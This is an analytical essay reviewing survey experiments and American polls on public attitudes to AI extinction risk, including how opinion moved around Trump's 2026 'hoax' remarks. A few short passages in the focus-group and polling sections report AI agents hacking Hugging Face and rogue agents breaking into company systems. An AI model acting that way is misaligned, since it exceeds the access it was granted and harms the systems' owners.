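Several teams have run survey experiments on the public, but nearly all the experiments tested warnings about AI risk. They are therefore better evidence on sceptics' complaints about alarm than on the effects of sceptics' own statements.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected in 2023 that talk of imagined future minds distracted from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested a version of this objection, with hypotheses and methods registered before data collection. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans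 in June.

Three of the four groups in each experiment read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content more than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

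Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The best evidence that it distracts from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

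The third experiment can't rule out a small distraction effect. Its coefficient and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop of half a point is very unlikely, but a drop of a tenth of a point is possible. People in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

However, the objection from Gebru and others is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This distinction is right because a survey respondent can worry about two things without worrying less about either, while a foundation with a fixed budget can only give more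 to one cause by giving less to another.

### Which warnings people say would move them

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which warnings would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

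The study used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four of the messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this for 15 sets in all. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, and the whole sample judged each message about 3,500 times. Forcing people to choose avoids the usual problem with ratings, where respondents give nearly everything a high score.

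Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst among most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those weapons could also kill huge numbers of people, so perhaps the strangeness of an AI catastrophe put people off rather than its size.

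Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so their ranking can't show whether any of the messages worked. The message in last place might still have persuaded many people, and the one in first place might have persuaded nobody. Their focus groups give some reason to suspect the latter. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme averages also depend on very few messages. A single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero, the middle of the scale.

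Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and finding it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated these mechanisms in an experiment on AI. They advise campaigners to begin with everyday harms and direct the resulting pressure towards safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They worry that such campaigns might stop at shallow measures. This matters for alignment research because mandatory testing would create demand for it, while a shallow measure such as an age limit on chatbots would create almost none.

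### Why fear and support can come apart

In her Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger compared frightening and hopeful warnings in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. A control group read no article about AI risk. The other three groups each read an article explaining that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because people lost control of them. One version focused only on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

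The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the frightening article, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern. In Roniger's study, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased it most, although the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Its readers were more inclined to think regulation would work, and they found their article more credible than readers of the frightening one found theirs.

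A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose someone supports a measure if

p × e × L > C,

where p is the probability they give to a catastrophe, e is the share of that risk they think the measure would remove, L is how bad the catastrophe would be, and C is what the measure costs. A frightening article might raise p from 2% to 6% but leave readers so pessimistic that e falls from 50% to 10%. The product p × e then drops from 1% to 0.6%, and support falls even though fear has tripled. A hopeful article that raises p only to 3% and leaves e at 50% increases the product to 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but psychologists have a well-known theory along the same lines, Kim Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992. According to Witte, frightened people act against a danger if they think they can do something effective about it, and otherwise tend to manage their fear instead,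 for instance by avoiding the subject.

Under the model, dismissals could also differ greatly in their effects. Huang's "0%" sets p to zero, so no measure passes, however effective people think it is. LeCun's claim that engineers will make AI safe also lowers p, but it implies that the problem can be solved, which might raise e and could in principle increase support. But e should measure what extra money or rules would add. If listeners conclude that developers will solve the problem anyway, as many of Gates's interviewees believed, they will think extra funding would achieve little.

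Support also depends on the policy. Roniger found that the frightening article did most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and that hopeful feelings were associated with less support for one. This makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure and an agency as a normal one. Roniger also found that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others but were less willing to regulate it, presumably because many distrust regulators.

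Roniger advises interpreting the results cautiously because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. Each emotional tone was also represented by only one article, so some other feature of the texts might explain the differences. The study randomized which article people read, but not how hopeful they felt or how effective they thought regulation would be, so its evidence that perceived effectiveness drives support is correlational.

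### Who delivers the message

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's effect on the environment in a survey of 2,142 Americans. Four groups read a short text that was either positive (AI saves energy) or negative (AI uses as much energy as some countries) and came from either a scientist or a journalist. A fifth group read nothing. The study therefore varied the message and the messenger separately, as any test of LeCun's personal influence would have to.

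The table gives the effects of the positive and negative texts compared with reading nothing, on scales from −100 to 100. It combines the results for both messengers.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will affect the environment positively | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will affect humanity positively | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
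| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

The messenger made hardly any difference. The positive text raised optimism about the environment by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist, and the negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. The messenger affected only one of the outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, which was how much people liked the idea of an AI-enabled fridge.

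This is weak evidence that LeCun's fame doesn't matter. The journalist in the experiment reported scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientific authority. Neither messenger was famous, and neither contradicted other scientists. The experiment does suggest that the word "scientist" adds little to a clear factual claim, so a dismissal of AI risk might work about as well when a newspaper paraphrases it.

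The texts moved beliefs about the environment by 20 to 30 points but support for regulation by only about five. So even a message that greatly changes what people believe about AI may only slightly change what they want the government to do. The reassuring text also had a smaller and less certain effect on support for regulation than the alarming one. That could be because people weigh bad news more heavily, or because the reassuring text was mainly about efficient buildings while the alarming one was about AI in general. The focus on buildings would also explain why the reassuring text raised support for heating and cooling subsidies so much.

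A speaker can also report what experts collectively think. Sander van der Linden and his colleagues developed the gateway belief model in 2015 to explain how such reports persuade people about climate change. In this model, many people underestimate how much scientists agree, and they raise their estimate when someone tells them the true figure. This estimate is the gateway belief. Raising it makes people more likely to accept the scientists' conclusion and to worry about climate change, which in turn increases their support for action.

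*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Telling people about a scientific consensus indirectly increased their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness. The message raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, and both were associated with more support. The effect ran more through hope among people who thought scientists worked well together, and more through beliefs among people who doubted it.

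Indirect effects of this kind are usually small, because each step passes on only part of the previous change. Suppose a message raises perceived agreement by 12 points out of 100, each of those points raises belief by 0.3 points, and each point of belief raises support by 0.3 points. The message then raises support by 12 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about one point. The later steps are also less certain than the first, since experimenters randomly assign the message but not the beliefs that follow from it. In this case, the support was for AI research in general, so a campaign that made people more hopeful about AI might increase funding for more capable systems without increasing funding for safety.

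How much people trust AI scientists could limit the effect of those scientists' warnings and reassurances. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared attitudes to AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It used Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of about 1,500 to 1,700 American adults per round, not an experiment. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness in 2025, against 3.56 for scientists in general, and climate scientists had scored 3.62 in 2023. Respondents rated AI scientists fairly well for competence (3.65) but lowest of all for avoiding unintended consequences (2.33).

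So Americans seem to regard AI scientists as able but not very careful. That probably makes it harder to persuade them that careful engineers will deal with the problem, but it could equally make them sceptical of warnings from the same profession.

Walter and colleagues also found that people who considered AI scientists credible, prudent and useful were more likely to support federal funding for AI research. Warnings that make AI scientists look reckless might therefore reduce support for funding AI research as a whole. But people who think AI scientists are reckless might want the government to fund alignment research for that reason. The surveys measured support only for AI research in general, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

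### A lecture at Harvard and two rounds of focus groups

Two other 2026 studies used longer, more realistic messages but had weaker designs. On 11 March, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

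The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similar rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about six points. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer each time, 29 gave a higher answer and six gave a lower one. Respondents chose from seven ranges of probability, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range.

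Newcomers changed the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers may have had more to learn, but they may also have been more eager to agree with the speaker. Without a control group, the study can't show whether the arguments or the occasion changed people's estimates. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of media coverage of existential risk, with American and Dutch participants, which also had no control group.

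The polling firm Engagious ran separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and in August 2026, and reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen. In July, the groups heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

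The researchers then left out the three executives and told participants how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that a real incident made catastrophic risks plausible in a way that the executives' warnings had not. This fits the finding that people respond best to concrete dangers, and casts doubt on the assumption that famous names are what persuades the public.

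However, the executives and the hack appeared in different scripts, which were presented to different people weeks apart. The researchers had also changed other parts of the script. For example, they added an admission that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the change. The conclusion is plausible, and a randomised study could easily check it.

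Participants in the July groups supported six specific safety policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If the same is true of the wider public, persuading people that extinction is science fiction might not reduce their support for testing. Conservatives preferred specific policies to the idea of "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

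### The missing experiments on dismissals

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see a prominent expert's dismissal of AI risk, a dispute between experts about it, or a party leader's opinion of it. Some studies come close. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about AI's benefits, but praising AI is different from denying that it is dangerous. Field's small reading test included no text dismissing AI risk. Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script. Its claims about health, food and the economy, which participants didn't believe, were also mostly promises of benefits.

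The closest study to a test of party leaders' messages is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a preregistered experiment in which Americans read about either Democratic or Republican candidates who had used AI deceptively. Participants also answered questions about whether governments should favour safety or innovation and whether to halt the development of powerful AI. The experiment tests how people react to misconduct by their own party, but not whether they adopt its view of AI risk.

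Polls have occasionally asked the public about statements that dismiss AI risk. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 32% of American voters agreed and 31% disagreed with a statement by Andreessen that developing AI was a moral obligation and "far from a risk that we should fear". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, which is closer to a real argument. Neither poll can show how hearing a dismissal affects people's views.

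The other gap is that none of these studies measures public support for spending money on alignment research, so they offer indirect evidence of it at best. Researchers usually ask how worried people are and whether they support regulating AI, and sometimes whether they would sign a petition or back a pause. Questions about research, such as those in the consensus experiments and the Annenberg surveys, refer to AI research in general.

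Filling both gaps would not be very expensive. Four groups could each read a different text: the stopping claim under LeCun's name, the same words without his name, LeCun's view alongside Bengio's, or something unrelated. Everyone would then divide a fixed sum among alignment research, other AI research and other sciences, so that nobody could favour everything at once. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups would require about 1,570 people in each, or some 6,300 in total, which is considerably fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

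### What climate experiments suggest

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best guide is probably research on climate change, where journalists used to give sceptics and mainstream scientists equal space. In a 2017 experiment, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker found that such coverage lowered people's estimates of how much climate scientists agree, especially among supporters of free markets. In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler found a similar problem even when participants saw how many experts were on each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling a near-consensus from a real split.

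If the gateway belief model is right, lowering people's estimate of expert agreement should make them worry less and, in turn, support action less. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes research that extends the model to misinformation that distorts people's idea of what experts think. By analogy, a television debate between LeCun and Bengio could lead viewers to think that AI experts are evenly divided, and therefore that no action is needed yet. The effect on support for action would probably be much smaller than the effect on perceived agreement.

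Climate research also suggests that better arguments may not be enough to change this. In *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, Kim (2025) gave 1,435 people different articles about the effects of climate change on Miami, or no article. Readers accepted the message more readily when the article explained how scientists had reached their conclusions than when it relied on expert authority. But they didn't become more supportive of climate policies.

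Political leaders may influence opinion more than scientists do, and not always in the direction they intend. *Party Cues in the News* combines nearly 200 opinion polls, an analysis of news coverage and an experiment with 3,000 Americans. It attributes some of the growth in climate scepticism to a backlash among Republicans against Democratic leaders' messages. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, gave 1,850 people an appeal about climate change from Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists, and found that Republican and military sources could make it more effective. One explanation is that people find a warning more persuasive when they don't expect it from that source. If so, a statement from LeCun in favour of alignment research might increase support more than another from Bengio.

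AI was much less partisan than climate change in early 2025. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. A party leader who took a clear position on AI risk could therefore still strongly influence which side people take. But experiments may exaggerate such effects. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) found that people barely changed their policy views when they learned the parties' positions from real news stories, which contain a lot of other information. Artificial texts had often produced strong effects.

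The comparison with climate change has a more basic weakness, which is that AI experts disagree about the risks. Balanced coverage of climate science misleads people because nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them, out of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of their lists. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been on about 12.5%.

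A debate between a sceptic and a worried scientist may therefore give a fairly accurate impression of expert opinion on extinction, though few researchers are probably as confident as LeCun. But it would mislead viewers about alignment research if they concluded that experts were equally divided over whether to do more of it, because a large majority in AI Impacts' survey wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Climate scientists agree with each other much more than this, but experimenters could still test whether hearing about the majority makes people more willing to pay for the research.

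## American polls before and after President Trump's "hoax" remarks

In September 2026, President Trump made the most prominent dismissal of AI risk so far. Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for months and continued afterwards, so their results are the best available record of how the public responded to a party leader. The results are hard to interpret because pollsters seldom repeated the same question and much else happened that month.

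### The events of September

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the company heads' calls for a slower pace had put AI risk in the news by Monday 14 September, when Trump dismissed the danger in conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. "The robots will not be taking over," he said, adding, "The whole thing is a hoax." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that by the next day he had also compared fears of AI on social media to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. That comparison probably gave Republicans a stronger signal than the word "hoax", because it placed AI risk among the accusations his political opponents had made against him. *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (EconoTimes) reports that Trump also wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

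Trump's officials attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Effective altruists have funded much of the research on alignment. Their movement dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think do the most good.

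The administration says it worries that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. Effective altruism is also a convenient opponent for Republicans. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. They describe the attacks as an attempt to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The label fits some of the targets poorly. Scribner notes that Amodei, for example, has never identified as an effective altruist.

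### Opinion before the remarks

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43% in YouGov's November 2023 poll and 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports. People can be concerned about something because they think it likely or because it would be terrible, so these figures don't show how many people expected AI to end the human race.

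The division by ideology came later. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Rising concern among liberals accounted for 19 points of the 20-point shift between the two groups.

Trump's remarks came too late to explain this swing. He spoke to Huang on 14 September, and YouGov had published its 2026 figures by the 15th, so most of the interviews, and probably all of them, came first. A small overlap is possible because YouGov sometimes completes a poll in a day, as it did with this question twice in 2023.

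The Pew Research Center also recorded a partisan shift when it asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to say so since 2021, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (Pew figures quoted by the blog prorevnews, 2026). Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows that they still disagreed about regulation. Among all adults, concern hardly changed after 2023. It was 52% that summer and again in late June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

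In early 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, might end the human race. Between 17 February and 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 adult citizens, of whom 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans held this view.

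Before the summer, Democrats and Republicans already differed by 9 to 24 points on some questions but barely differed on others. For example, YouGov (2026) found between 29 May and 1 June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and found small gaps between the parties on every major safety measure. When voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the standards. In each party, 72% supported mandatory testing before release. 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

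The AI Policy Institute found a narrow partisan gap and Annenberg a wide one partly because their questions were worded differently. Annenberg asked people to judge the government, and many Republicans dislike the idea of it doing more. The institute described particular safeguards, and its question about standards offered only one alternative, having no rules at all. Some of its other questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement, though that doesn't explain why the parties were so close.

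Trump's ratings on AI were poor before his "hoax" remarks. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on 14 September, reported that 57% of the 1,000 people polled said he had handled the issue poorly, up 7 points from March, while 23% said he had handled it well.

### Opinion after the remarks

Nolan and Forlini write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and they cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll doesn't support this, because a single poll can't show growth. Politico published it on 16 September, so most or all of the interviews presumably came before Trump's remarks, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) connects the result with earlier warnings from industry figures.

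In one later series, by contrast, opinion of AI improved. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Republicans were more favourable than Americans overall. This is one of the few comparisons by the same pollster before and after the remarks, and it is consistent with a modest response to Trump. But people can like AI more because they find it useful, and still want it controlled.

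Most pollsters found widespread worry in the weeks after the remarks. More than half of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that the public wants to slow development without stopping it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

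Between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans can't show whether Trump influenced opinion without a party breakdown of the same question from before his remarks on the 14th. The 29% also excludes Republicans who thought the risks were somewhat serious.

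AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. It found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

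A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters over the six days to 5 October found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site yam News. Of all voters, 57%, including a third of Republicans, said the administration wasn't taking AI risks seriously enough, or at all, and 62% feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

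The table shows the results by party or ideology. The last column is the Democratic or liberal figure minus the Republican or conservative one.

| Interviews | Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| June 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
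| 17 Feb. to 20 March 2026 | Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| 29 May to 1 June | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| 10 to 11 June | AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited | 61% | 52% | +9 |
| 10 to 11 June | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, not no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Published by 15 Sept. | YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 |
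| 18 to 21 Sept. | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| 24 to 28 Sept. | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| 30 Sept. to 5 Oct. | Reuters/Ipsos | Supports stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | +19 |

Trump's ratings on AI stayed low into the autumn. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC finding that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in November, 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes. These figures are hard to compare because pollsters differ in how readily they let people say they don't know. There is no sign that his remarks won the public over. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists AI with tariffs and the war with Iran as issues on which Trump is at odds with voters.

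### Whether Republicans followed Trump

Someone follows a party cue if they change their view because a leader of their party has taken a position. To detect this in polls, a pollster has to ask similar samples the same question shortly before and after the leader speaks. If Republicans are following a cue from President Trump, they should move towards his position more than other people do, and those who heard his remarks should move most. Democrats might move away from his position in reaction, which would also be an effect of the cue.

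The question about AI's speed comes closest to such a comparison. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was 12 points lower in AP-NORC's September poll than in YouGov's poll at the start of June, while the share of Democrats was 5 points higher. The gap between the parties therefore grew by 17 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of that. AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the margin on the difference between them is about √(4.3² + 4.7²), or 6.4 points.

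Subtracting one party's change from the other's cancels out any error that the two pollsters' methods introduced equally for everybody, but a change of wording can affect the parties differently. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development in the United States, which may have made Republicans think of the race with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters in the Politico poll were particularly likely to want to keep the American lead. The two polls were also nearly four months apart, and Trump had been promoting AI throughout. The comparison is consistent with Republicans following him, but it does little to show that they did.

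Answers to the questions on regulation don't support the idea that Trump's remarks turned many Republicans against safety rules. Annenberg found a 24-point gap in the spring and Reuters/Ipsos found a 19-point gap in October, with Republicans slightly more in favour of regulation in the later poll. The wording changed here too, but such a shift would probably have been at least partly visible in a poll that ended three weeks after the remarks.

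The split over extinction had also been widening before Trump's remarks. Most of the change was among liberals, but if conservatives had been taking their lead from a president who calls the danger a hoax, their own views would have changed more. Liberals may have been reacting over a longer period to Trump's well-known enthusiasm for AI, or they may have come to distrust the technology executives who had grown close to him, but the polls don't show why their views changed.

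News of the break-ins is another explanation for rising concern. Quinnipiac's report opens with the recent warnings about "rogue AI agents", and yam News mentions agents out of control and intrusions into company systems. Such events should have worried people in both parties, which could hide the effect of a dismissal. If the news raised concern by 10 points in both parties and Trump's remarks then lowered it by 10 points among Republicans, Democrats would end up 10 points more concerned and Republicans unchanged. The polls would look the same if Republicans had ignored both the news and the president. Reporters also covered the warnings, the hacks and Trump's answer together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

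Question wording alone can give very different impressions of public opinion. In a poll that ended on 3 June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could "potentially threaten human survival". Some opinion may have changed over the summer, but most of the gap is presumably because one question was about what people expect and the other about what worries them. Anyone comparing a figure from before Trump's remarks with one from after them could therefore find almost any trend, depending on which questions they chose.

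There are also reasons to expect a weak effect. Republicans heard more than one message from their own side. Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally, was calling for federal action on AI, as was the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Around the time of the Reuters/Ipsos interviews, Trump himself said that several AI developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to want such principles. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better able to handle AI, while roughly three in ten trusted neither party.

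*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of a poll of 1,007 likely voters, reports that Republicans put safety ahead of innovation by 73% to 18%. The poll ran on 15 and 16 September, as the remarks were spreading, which would make it the most direct evidence, but the summary doesn't name a pollster. The sample size and weighting resemble those of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, though many online polls use similar methods. The result shouldn't count for much until a pollster takes responsibility for it. Even then, it couldn't show a change, because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

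The polls show that Americans had begun to divide over the risk of extinction by AI before Trump called it a hoax, and that most Republicans still wanted stricter rules three weeks after he did. It is still unknown whether he made Republicans less worried than they would otherwise have been. YouGov could help answer this by repeating its question about the end of the human race and asking people whether they had heard Trump's remarks. A randomised experiment would be more convincing, because people who hear political news differ from those who don't.

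### Approval of safety rules and approval of research

In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of voters, including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is close to LeCun's "you just don't build it", restated as a rule for companies. Voters could support it because they think companies are nowhere near demonstrating control and need much more alignment research, or because they think control is simple and companies should just be made to prove they have it.

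In the June survey, 86% also wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute didn't specify how the switch would work, and noted in its report that academics have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem. A voter who imagines a switch on the wall of a data centre, roughly as LeCun described it in Paris, has no reason to think that guaranteeing one would require research.

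Even a binding rule might not lead to more alignment research, because a company could meet a weak standard by hiring auditors, improving its sandboxes or writing more reports. Voters can also support a rule on companies at no obvious cost to themselves, whereas money for research grants could otherwise go to hospitals or tax cuts. The polls measure worry, the preferred speed of development and approval of rules, but not what people would give up to pay for alignment research.

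Many of those who favour rules also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, the danger that most alignment researchers emphasise. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Better alignment only partly addresses misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user intends will do so for a criminal too, unless its developer has also trained it to refuse. A Republican could therefore agree with Trump that robots won't take over and still want strict rules to stop people from misusing AI.

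Most of the public did not treat AI as a priority before the events of the summer. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters put it among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. When so few voters prioritize AI, a politician has little reason to fear losing votes by calling the danger a hoax, even when most voters disagree.

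## What policymakers did with the warnings and the dismissals

Few voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, so politicians are fairly free to decide which experts to believe. Their decisions suggest that dismissals have affected their sense of urgency about AI risk more than their support for alignment research. Several governments have called the danger remote and still asked for this research, sometimes in the same document.

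A dismissal can be shown to have changed a decision if officials cited the statement or its author, if they decided soon after hearing it, and if no other cause, such as competition with China, lobbying or cost, explains the decision equally well. Few decisions meet all three conditions. The test works better for warnings than for dismissals, because ministers usually give a speech explaining why they are founding an institute but may write nothing down when they shelve a proposal.

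### The White House in 2016

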